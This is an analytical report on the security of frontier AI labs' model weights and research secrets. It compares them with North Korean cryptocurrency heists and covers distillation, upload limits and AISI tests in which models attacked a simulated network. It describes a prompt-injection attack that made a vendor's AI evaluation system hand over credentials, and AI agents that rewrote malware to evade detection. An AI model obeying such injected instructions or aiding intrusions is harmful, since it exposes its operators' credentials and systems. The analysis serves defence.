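Two people familiar with the security reviews told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below security level 3 (SL-3) on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop criminals but not leading state hacking services. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how well both labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the labs could do much more and that the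 government should require them to.

Many outlets repeated the finding, sometimes less carefully. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below level 3 and omits the possibility that they had reached it. All this coverage is based on one newspaper article, which Reuters said it could not independently verify. Without the reviews, outsiders can't tell which of RAND's recommended measures the companies lacked.

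Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. The objection is serious because outsiders cannot see many of the most important protections, such as two-party authorisation and rules about which programs may run. Assessors who could not examine these protections might have rated Anthropic too low, or too high if its controls had gaps known only to its staff.

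Anthropic's own position on state attackers, however, is close to what the assessors reportedly found. Its August 2026 risk report covers ASL-3, the set of protections it applies to its more capable models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed these protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws are "out of scope". Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

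Anthropic had already narrowed its commitment on insiders on 14 May 2025, shortly before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections, it also said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. RAND's level 3 is meant to withstand insiders as well as criminals, so the exclusion could help explain a rating just below it.

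"Out of scope" means that Anthropic does not promise to stop these attackers, though it may still have defences against them. The wording leaves some uncertainty about whether the company's standard covers attacks like those on cryptocurrency firms. Anthropic has said that its standard covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods but not those that single out the company, for example with novel exploits or compromised insiders. The hackers who robbed DMM Bitcoin and Bybit chose their victims carefully, but no published account suggests that they needed an unknown software flaw. Anthropic's safeguards might stop a similar attack, but its stated scope does not commit it to doing so.

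The August report gives three reasons why protecting weights will become harder. Anthropic runs its models on a growing number of computing providers, some with weaker security than others. Better AI models help attackers faster than defenders can adapt. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through ordinary access, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. The report lists ten controls, including upload limits and two-party approval, but Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version. Withholding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but without the caveats the public can't judge how complete the protections are.

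### What the lack of a confirmed theft can mean

A state could have stolen a model's weights without the public finding out. A theft from a cryptocurrency exchange shows up on the public ledger, but copying weights leaves the originals in place. The public would learn of a theft of weights only from the lab, a government, the thief or a leaker.

The lab, governments and the thieves might each be unable or unwilling to report a theft of model weights. The lab might not have noticed the theft, or might wait before publishing. Anthropic disclosed the contractors' misuse of its models about four months after stopping it. Governments may stay silent to protect an investigation or an intelligence source. A state that wanted the model for its own research or military use would have no reason to announce the theft.

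The lack of a confirmed case is still evidence against the most visible kinds of theft. If a thief had published a frontier model's weights or sold them widely, researchers would probably have recognised the model. American officials have also been keen to publicise AI espionage. The FBI director and the director of national intelligence both commented on a case involving a single recorder in a conference room. A theft that many people knew about would be hard to keep secret while several newspapers are investigating the subject. But if only the thieves or a few officials knew about a theft, there might be no public sign of it.

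The public cases also give a distorted picture of attackers' methods. American prosecutors can arrest an engineer who lives in California and publish the evidence, but they can rarely arrest a hacker in Pyongyang or Beijing. Thefts by employees would therefore make up a large share of the known cases even if remote break-ins were more common. Failed attacks are also likely to be missing, because a company has little reason to describe an email that its filters blocked, although OpenAI did so in 2024.

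These cases also don't show which labs attackers target most. Anthropic appears in them often partly because it publishes long risk reports and had to describe its risks to investors before listing its shares. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A lab that had suffered the same incidents but disclosed fewer of them would appear safer than Anthropic.

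## Which ways of gaining access would work against AI labs

North Korean hackers and hired workers used the pretexts below to get into cryptocurrency firms and software suppliers. The times run from the first known contact or infection until the theft or, for attacks on software suppliers, until malicious code went out to customers.

| Case | Pretext | First person or supplier reached | Time taken | Safeguard that failed | How it was noticed |
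|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin (2022) | Job offer, according to two anonymous sources | Engineer at Sky Mavis | Under three months | Five signatures out of nine | A user could not withdraw funds, six days later |
| Atlanta blockchain company (2022) | Job application under a stolen identity | The company itself, as employer | About 15 months after hiring | Vetting of new staff | Unclear |
| 3CX (2023) | None; a tainted trading program | 3CX employee, on a personal computer | Unclear, possibly over a year | Digital signature on the program | Customers' security products flagged the application |
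| JumpCloud (2023) | Unspecified deception | JumpCloud engineer | Seven days | Clean-up after the first alert | Security alert within three days; affected customers found after 15 |
| DMM Bitcoin (2024) | Recruiter's coding test | Employee of Ginco, the wallet supplier | About two months | Approval of transfer requests | The exchange found the loss, probably within hours |
| Radiant Capital (2024) | Former contractor asking for comments | Radiant developer | 35 days | Three signatures out of eleven | No warning recognised before the loss |
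| Bybit (2025) | Fake stock-investment simulator | Developer at Safe, the wallet supplier | 17 days | Three approvals through one page | The finance chief reported the ether gone after half an hour |
| axios (2026) | Company founder's invitation to a meeting | Lead maintainer | About two weeks | Login to the maintainer's account | Outsiders spotted it after about 40 minutes |
| Drift Protocol (2026) | Trading firm seeking business | Several contributors | About six months | Two approvals out of five | No warning reported before the withdrawals |
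| Binance (2026) | Tampered tool, then a job interview | Two engineers | Four to five months | Control of access to the signing service | Internal alert about large transfers |

In nine of the ten cases, hackers began by infecting an individual's computer, although Drift only suspects this and the account of the Ronin infection is anonymous. Most of these people were programmers with an ordinary reason to open a file or run a program. The hackers then used accounts, approvals and updates that looked genuine to the people and systems checking them. In five cases (3CX, JumpCloud, DMM Bitcoin, Bybit and axios), they reached their eventual victims through another organisation's staff or product.

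CertiK, a company that audits blockchain code, sees the same pattern across nearly a decade of North Korean operations. In a statement quoted by Modern Consensus, it said the attackers' main way in "has rarely been code. It has almost always been people". CertiK earns money by looking for flaws in code, so it has no obvious reason to play them down.

The Atlanta company is the clearest exception, because it gave the alleged thief access as part of a job. 3CX is another, because the employee found the trading program on its maker's website, so the attackers didn't have to pose as anyone. Security tools and outsiders also uncovered the attacks on software suppliers, whereas cryptocurrency firms usually noticed missing money. At Binance, an internal alert about large transfers started the investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack*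 (2026), but the thieves took most of the money within about 20 minutes.

The judgments below are about whether a tactic would get attackers into a lab or one of its suppliers, not whether they could then reach the weights. A tactic carries over fully if public evidence shows that frontier labs share the condition it relied on, and partly if the evidence covers only part of that condition. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the answer is "not known."

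### Recruiters

The fake recruiters who targeted cryptocurrency firms needed an employee who would privately consider another job and a work computer that would run a stranger's code. AI companies clearly have such employees. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files while a Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The North Korean group WaterPlum already poses as AI companies to infect job applicants. As at an exchange, an AI company employee who becomes suspicious after an interview may keep quiet because reporting it would reveal that they were considering another job. Employees may be even more reluctant to report it at a lab that has just hired dozens of counterintelligence staff.

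A lab's engineers can receive and believe a fake recruiter's offer, but it is harder to say whether their computers would run the coding test that comes with it. A computer that accepted only approved software would probably have stopped the tests used against Ginco and Binance, but outsiders can't see which programs the labs allow.

### False business contacts

The Radiant and Drift hackers relied on staff who dealt with outsiders and either could approve transactions themselves or worked closely with people who could. AI labs also deal with many outsiders, and hackers have already posed as a ChatGPT user to reach OpenAI's staff and as an Anthropic employee to reach policy experts. Both attempts involved far less effort than the one at Drift.

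A large lab can keep staff who meet customers apart from staff who handle weights, which would be difficult for a project the size of Drift. The lab would also have to keep the two groups from sharing files, because Radiant's developers infected one another by passing on a PDF. Published accounts do not show how far labs have separated staff and files in this way, so the success of false contacts against cryptocurrency firms is only a partial guide to whether they would work against labs.

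### Compromised suppliers

Only attacking through suppliers carries over fully to AI labs. OpenAI's software production process ran the malicious axios update, and the misuse of Anthropic's Mythos Preview began with contractors at companies that supply its training data.

Criminals have started to target the AI industry's suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted over the previous eight months, describes a Russian-speaking operation that used to target hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The attackers broke into an AI vendor and stole API keys for several companies' models. They then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting one successful method slightly for each. Their stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. They tried more than a dozen routes, and all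 of them failed. According to Anthropic, the stolen keys belonged to its customers, and the attackers never got into its own systems.

Such a key would not have given them the weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not reported that any weights were exposed in their known supplier incidents. So there is strong evidence that outsiders can get into a lab's software and services through a supplier, but only weak evidence about how much further they could go.

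### Infected developer computers

Hackers changed what Bybit's executives saw by compromising one developer's laptop at Safe, while the Binance hackers needed three engineers' machines. Only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets, a person familiar with the theft said in a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. That restriction did not stop the hackers, but it probably explains some of the months they spent finding the right people.

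Programmers at labs presumably install outside software like other programmers, and attackers already use AI tools as bait. The first Binance engineer was searching for an AI coding tool when the computer was infected. Anthropic reports that criminals set up websites offering cheap access to leading models and persuaded visitors to install fake versions of popular AI coding tools, including its own Claude Code. The fake tools stole the passwords and session tokens on the victim's computer, including any new token that replaced a stolen one. Anthropic describes the victims as people looking for a discount, not as staff of AI labs.

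The tactic partly applies to AI labs. Their developers face the same kinds of malicious software, but the labs have not disclosed what an attacker could reach from an infected laptop.

### Stolen sessions

The intruders at Ginco and Safe passed as employees because the companies' systems accepted session tokens that the hackers had copied. Other kinds of company have the same weakness. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft cloud login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, according to Anthropic. In another break-in, they started with one stolen developer token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

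A lab can tie each session to a computer the lab issued, so that a copied token doesn't work on any other machine. This would not stop hackers who worked through the infected computer itself. No published account shows which labs have this protection or which of their systems it covers, so it is not known whether the tactic would work against AI labs. But companies growing this fast probably haven't protected every system.

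### False employees

North Korean workers need an employer that hires remotely and cannot tell who is doing the work. Anthropic has confirmed that people apply to it under false identities, but has not confirmed whether any were hired. The evidence about suppliers is clearer, because the company has acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got work on its human feedback platforms before April 2026.

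An impostor abroad would find it harder to pose as an engineer who works in a lab's offices, because a laptop farm only disguises the location of remote workers. Requiring office work protects less against disloyal employees such as Ding, who worked for Google under his own name. Weights have also leaked without any known break-in. RAND noted in 2024, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked permanently.

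According to Modern Consensus, CertiK says that North Korean workers inside many decentralised finance projects have passed intelligence to state hacking units. If so, a junior employee could help hackers without being able to copy anything valuable. Government reports support only the weaker conclusion that the workers and some hackers share managers and internet connections. There is good evidence that false employees could get into AI labs as contractors, but very little that they could do so as engineers close to the weights.

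### Internal AI tools

The Binance hackers used an internal AI tool to get from one engineer's computer into the systems of two other engineers. This presumably worked because the tool, or the account using it, had access to more than the infected computer did. Binance has not explained how the hackers did it, so it is difficult to check for the same weakness elsewhere.

The criminals who later attacked thirty AI companies first broke into a vendor in the AI industry. They fed malicious instructions to an AI system that the vendor used for automated evaluations, and it gave them the credentials it held. They did this from outside, whereas the Binance hackers had already infected an employee's computer. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys and the connections they give AI agents as carefully as the credentials for their main systems.

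AI labs have good reason to worry about this tactic, though it is not known whether it would work against them. After the theft, Binance said it was planning joint work with leading AI companies, so labs may learn more before the public does.

### Biases in the published cases

Nearly all these cases are successful attacks, so they cannot show how often a false recruiter or business contact fails. Constantin reports one of the few figures on failures. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, or more than one a week. Michael Barnhart, the DTEX researcher, told Reuters that the exchange was "just getting barraged".

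Those 57 threats may include anything from a blocked email to a break-in that almost worked, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. But they suggest that most attempts fail and that the attackers can afford this, since one success brought in $6.3 billion. AI labs publish even less about failed attacks, so their known incidents are a poor guide to how likely each tactic is to work, though a single success shows that a tactic can work.

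Victims wrote or commissioned many of the reports, and a company that has lost its customers' money would rather blame a brilliant attacker than admit it was careless. Radiant and Binance both stressed how hard the attacks on them had been to detect. Managers also find it less embarrassing to admit that an employee was deceived than that a system was badly designed. The published cases may therefore overstate the role of deception and understate that of poor design.

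The accounts are most reliable where people with opposing interests agree, as the investigators for Bybit and Safe did, or where police investigated, as at Ginco. They are least reliable for Ronin and Binance. Binance promised a detailed technical post-mortem in its first notice, and its 3 November report was an initial one, so details may still change.

RAND's work on model weights offers a partial check because it did not rely on cryptocurrency thefts. For each way of reaching the weights, RAND's researchers looked for cases where it had worked in a real attack on any digital system, though they included a few methods on expert testimony alone. Their list includes stolen credentials, unauthorised code and compromised suppliers. RAND's estimates of each method's feasibility are less solid, because most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

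The labs also have far more money and security staff than Radiant or Drift, where a few people approved everything, which is a good reason not to treat those two projects as models of a lab. This argument is weaker against the comparison with Binance, which held assets of about $171 billion and had a security team that caught the first infection. A large company also has more ways in. Anthropic depends on many computing providers and thousands of contractors, and Google did not stop Ding from copying files for 11 months. The labs can afford strong defences, but that does not mean they already have them. The December 2026 security reviews reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level.

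### What AI does to the cost of an attack

In RAND's classification, stronger operations need more people, with ten in the third class and 100 in the fourth. AI may be weakening that link. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operation each attacked many victims in ways that Anthropic thinks would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

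Anthropic says that the espionage operation fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Its AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Human operators mainly stepped in to refine the instructions. Binance's security software missed the malware in the coding test, and this kind of automation would make unfamiliar malware easier to produce.

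Previously unknown software flaws may also become easier to find. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates, whose automated research found several such flaws in a major security product. One of the group's processes identified more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month. This matters for Anthropic's own defences because its current standard is not meant to stop state attackers who combine unknown flaws.

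Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only the misuse of its own models. It judged, rather than measured, how many people an operation would once have needed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes more modest claims. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that they are faster, more persistent and cheaper. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects faster and more efficient attacks but no fundamental change in what attackers want.

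The two accounts probably differ because the NCSC described attacks that used widely available tools across many sectors, while Anthropic picked out unusual ones. Both accounts say that the resources needed for attacks are falling. For the tactics in the table, that matters more than new flaws, which the North Korean hackers rarely seem to have needed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tested whether models can carry out part of an attack without guidance. It built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section and no further guidance. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every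 completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are well below the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur's operation.

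An attacker could not get the same result just by paying for access to the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network also had no security staff to watch it or respond to alarms, and one of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The whole network ran on the company's own machines, whereas AI labs depend heavily on cloud providers.

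The models also had an easier start than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. And Zero Energy had no real users to deceive. The test is therefore weak evidence about how hackers first get in, the stage that involves recruiters and false contacts, and better evidence about what they could do next.

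In the North Korean cases, this later stage took time and skill. The hackers spent two weeks studying Safe's cloud account before they changed its website. If AI can do such work for a few hundred dollars, deceiving people becomes a larger share of an attack's cost. AI can help with that too, by writing messages or generating a face for a video call, but it can't attend conferences in several countries, as the false traders did in the Drift case. It would more easily reduce the cost of an operation like the one against Radiant, which began with a single Telegram message.

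Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve on AISI's results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although most of the operations that Anthropic describes combined human attackers with models.

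## How taking model weights differs from taking cryptocurrency

The hackers in the cryptocurrency cases spent weeks or months getting in and then took most of the money within minutes. A thief who got as far into an AI lab would still have to copy out a very large file, which gives the lab more time to react. But once the thief has the file, the lab is in a worse position than an exchange that has been robbed.

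### Sending a message and copying a file

A cryptocurrency transfer is a short signed message, and a billion dollars moves as quickly as one dollar. By contrast, a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Toner heads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

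The size of model weights does little to protect them unless a lab also limits how much data can leave its data centre. Toner told the senators that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. An upload limit would not protect a cryptocurrency exchange, because a signed transfer is small enough to fit under it.

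The minimum time to copy all the weights is their size divided by the limit. Their size is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. The leading American labs do not publish parameter counts for their best models, so the figures here are estimates. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes a frontier model of about one terabyte, the size of a trillion parameters at one byte each. It uses 100 gigabytes a day as an example limit.

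1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 100 gigabytes a day = 10 days

A model of several terabytes would take several times as long to copy. But a lab cannot set the limit below what it has to send its customers, and the post estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. A limit that high would allow a full copy in about one day. Brown (2026) also found that attackers could shrink weights before copying them, so defenders would have less time than this calculation suggests. However, ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a lab that compressed its answers to customers could set a tighter limit without withholding any.

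In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt claims no expertise in security, and both estimates are guesses that depend on figures only the labs have.

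Extra time helps defenders only if someone notices the copying. Sky Mavis took six days to discover the Ronin theft, which would be soon enough to interrupt copying that takes ten days but not copying that takes one. The 3CX hackers stayed hidden for months.

A limit also covers only the connection it is on. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a thief who controls the servers that answer customers. The size of the weights and the predictability of normal traffic help the defender there, although the volume of that traffic helps the thief. The paper does not cover theft through a developer's laptop or theft of the hardware itself. Most of the cryptocurrency hackers worked through employees' computers, so a lab would need similar limits wherever it keeps a copy of the weights, including the systems its researchers use for tests.

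Stopping a theft partway would also probably do more to protect model weights than cryptocurrency. If Binance had stopped the thieves halfway, they would have kept half the money. Someone who stole half of a model's weights probably wouldn't have a working model, though the fragment might reveal something about how the lab built it.

### Noticing a theft

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a lab won't find anything missing, as an exchange eventually does when its coins are stolen. The lab has to detect the copying as it happens or find traces of it later. Finding traces may be hard, since the hackers at Radiant, Bybit and Binance all removed evidence from the computers they had used.

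Outsiders can also do much less to help when weights are stolen. Chainalysis could name a suspect in the Binance theft within hours because anyone can read the ledger. The records of who opened a file of weights belong to the lab and its cloud providers. A tracing company could compile a total for stolen models, as TRM Labs has done for coins, only if the victims shared those records.

Investigators might be able to identify a stolen model if the thief offered it to the public. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Bessent was accusing Chinese labs of building their models on "theft", in a dispute that mainly concerned imitation rather than copied weights. Investigators might use a similar test on a suspected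 copy, but they could not test a model that the thief used only in private.

### Undoing a theft

Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about 45% of the stolen cryptocurrency, but nobody can freeze model weights on a thief's computer. Munchables recovered its money when the developer who robbed it handed back the keys. A thief who returned model weights could keep a copy, and the lab would have no way to check. For the same reason, a lab that paid a ransom would have to trust the thief to keep their word.

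An exchange can also replace stolen coins with others, as Binance did, because bitcoins are interchangeable. A lab still has its weights after someone copies them, so it has nothing to replace. The harm is that the thief can run the model without the lab's account checks and retrain it, perhaps to remove its safeguards.

The commercial value of a stolen copy falls with time. RAND reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could train an equally good model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, so having the stolen copy would save it much less. A thief who wanted the model for hacking would still have plenty of time to use it during those two years.

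### Who would want the weights

North Korea steals cryptocurrency because it can spend it. The coins have a public price, and North Korea's launderers accept them almost immediately. Model weights have no comparable market. A seller would have to find a buyer with the right equipment and prove that the file was genuine, and each buyer could resell it. A government that needs money for missiles therefore has good reason to keep robbing exchanges. Still, North Korea might want a model for its own hackers, who otherwise depend on accounts that AI companies can close, or it might sell a copy to another state.

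Other attackers have different reasons for taking weights. Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that weights and other AI assets had become targets for "espionage, extortion, and resource theft", as quoted by CNN. A spy could use a stolen model without selling it or telling anyone. An extortionist only needs the lab to fear that the weights will be published, and might not have to run the model.

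To run a frontier model at a useful speed, a thief would need enough AI chips to hold a terabyte or more in memory. Serving a small group of users would take far fewer chips than serving millions of customers. The thief would also avoid most of the cost of developing the model.

China fits this description better than North Korea. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that American export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. It says that China's government and AI developers are trying to make up for the shortage by getting more chips, conducting industrial espionage and imitating American models. The shortage makes stolen weights more valuable, because training a comparable model takes so much computing power, but it also limits how widely a thief could offer the model.

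That limit matters less to an army or an intelligence service, which may have only a few thousand users. CNAS cites a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan that has worked with a company on a system using DeepSeek's AI. The model was Chinese and nobody had to steal it, so the example shows demand for capable AI rather than attempted theft. A state or company that can run a frontier model but cannot yet train one as good probably has the strongest motive to steal one.

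### Distillation as a cheaper route

A competitor can get part of the weights' value without obtaining them, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation, and labs routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around restrictions, and saved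 time and money on training.

A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Distillers pose as customers, so defences around the weights do not stop them. But distillers get less than someone who steals the weights. Toner explains that distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of training its own model, but cannot take a whole model. The developer still needs chips, engineers and a model to improve.

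Experts disagree about how much these companies gained from distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' work, whereas Toner thinks it is probably not even the main reason they keep up with American labs. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mostly to a change in training method, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

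Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that Anthropic had linked only 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. The counts include only the activity Anthropic detected on its own models, so DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models.

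The companies keep using distillation, and CNAS infers from this that it benefits them. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the benefit properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled material, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish, but some dates in their advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have given the wrong end date. The public evidence for large-scale distillation is stronger than the public evidence that the companies' progress depends on it.

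The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. TNW objects that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to know.

If these measures prevent distillation, they could make the weights a more attractive target, as Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report. This is plausible because distillation is cheap and carries less legal risk than a break-in. Sokhansanj notes that breaking a provider's terms of use does not generally violate the main American hacking law, though using false identities to evade a ban might. A developer that could no longer distill a model would have more to gain from stealing it.

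So far, Chinese developers seem to have switched to distilling other models instead of stealing weights. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI acted against distillation in 2026. This evidence would not include unreported thefts, but developers have little need to steal weights while they can distill another leading model. The argument that such restrictions encourage theft would be stronger if all the leading labs blocked distillation together, which sharing information could help them do.

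The risk of theft is a reason to protect the weights while also countering distillation, not a reason to leave distillation alone. Toner warns that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw effort away from guarding against break-ins and disloyal employees. Some attackers have a reason to steal the weights even if distillation is left unrestricted. An intelligence service that wants to run an American model in secret and without safeguards, for example, cannot get that through distillation.

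### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Labs also have secrets as easy to carry away as a private key. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build and run. These insights range from tens of thousands of lines of code to ideas that fit into a few sentences. RAND's example of a small one is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design most current language models use. Participants in its study said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

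| | Private key | Model weights | Algorithmic insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few dozen characters | Terabytes | A sentence to a large body of code |
| Where the owner keeps it | One device, or in pieces on several | Servers, with extra copies for testing | Code, documents, messages and people's memories |
| What a thief still needs | A way to launder the money | Chips to run the model | Chips, data and engineers to train a model |
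| How long it stays valuable | Until the owner moves the funds | Until equally good models are easy to get | Weeks to years |

An upload limit doesn't protect an insight that someone can repeat in a sentence, and hackers who want one may not need to reach the servers where a lab keeps its weights. Toner cites an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. The recorder hidden in OpenAI's conference room could have picked up similar secrets.

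The cryptocurrency hackers often had this kind of access long before they could take any money. At Ginco, for example, they got into the internal communications system about two weeks before the DMM Bitcoin theft. At an AI lab, attackers could steal secrets just by reading such messages. A fake recruiter might not need malware, because a candidate who wants to impress an interviewer may talk about unpublished work.

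Even so, a stolen insight is harder to use than a stolen key. Anyone with the key can take the money, but making full use of a training method requires enough computing power, data and skilled staff. A thief without these could still sell the method to someone who has them. An insight can also be more valuable than the weights of a single model, because a developer can apply it to every later model. RAND gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A company that learned this technique before it was published could have improved each new model it built.

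Labs have to share many insights widely so that their engineers can use them. An exchange can lock a key in a device that never reveals it, but researchers have to know a method to use it. RAND therefore recommends dividing knowledge into compartments, so that one disloyal or deceived employee cannot reveal everything. It warns that a coding assistant with broad access could undermine these divisions by showing staff material they aren't allowed to see.

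RAND based its findings on published literature, a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. It identified 44 ways of obtaining insights, six of them new since its earlier work on model weights. The experts considered several feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and leaks by former employees. They worried most about people, who may accidentally give something away in casual conversation. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how often insights leak. Such leaks would be hard to count because a leaked idea can look like an independent discovery.

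RAND has five security levels for insights, based on the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The first two mostly require ordinary good practice. The third, which covers criminal groups and insiders, would require a lab to ban personal devices and removable storage from AI research. The fourth adds strict rules on foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. The fifth would restrict work on the most sensitive insights to approved secure sites, possibly with living quarters for staff.

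The experts disagreed about whether the stricter measures would be worthwhile, though both sides generally accepted that the measures would slow research and that state spies were a real danger. A lab could move its weights to a few well-guarded servers without changing most employees' working day, but restricting what its researchers know would also mean restricting whom they talk to and where they work.

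## Which defences have worked

The best public evidence is for defences that stop hackers at first contact, such as employees reporting strange messages and employers checking applicants' identities. There is much less evidence for controls that would matter once hackers were inside an AI lab, such as two-party authorisation and upload limits. These may work well, but nobody has published an account of how they performed against a serious attack.

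A defence may have stopped a real attack, limited the damage from one, or passed a realistic exercise, or it may be supported only by experts' recommendations. Companies seldom describe attacks that failed, so a lack of evidence often means only that nobody has published any.

### A false applicant at Kraken

Kraken's *How we identified a North Korean hacker* describes an applicant for an engineering job at the American exchange. The applicant joined the first call under a name that didn't match the résumé, then quickly changed it. Their voice also switched occasionally, which Kraken took as a sign that someone was coaching them.

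Other companies in the industry had warned Kraken that North Korean hackers were applying for jobs at cryptocurrency firms, and Kraken had received a list of email addresses linked to the group. One of the addresses belonged to someone who had applied for a job at Kraken. Kraken's security team traced it to a network of false identities, several of which had already been used to get jobs at other companies. The applicant's identity document also appeared to have been altered, probably using details stolen in an identity theft two years earlier.

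Kraken continued the interviews to learn how the applicant worked. In the last one, its chief security officer and several colleagues asked the applicant to confirm their location, hold up an identity document and recommend restaurants in the city where they claimed to live. The applicant became flustered and could not answer convincingly. McGrath (2025) reports in *A North Korean agent applied for a job* that a simple question about Halloween also caught the applicant out.

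By then Kraken was already confident it was dealing with an impostor, so the case is better evidence for sharing lists of known addresses than for asking surprise questions. The companies that hired people under the other identities had presumably interviewed them too. Questions about a city would also fail to expose an American whom the North Koreans had paid to sit the interview, a practice the FBI described in October 2026. To catch that, an employer has to check that the person who starts work is the person it interviewed.

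AI labs could exchange such lists with little effort. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions sharing what the company learns with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but does not specify whether this includes details of suspicious applicants.

### A stranger's project at BitMEX

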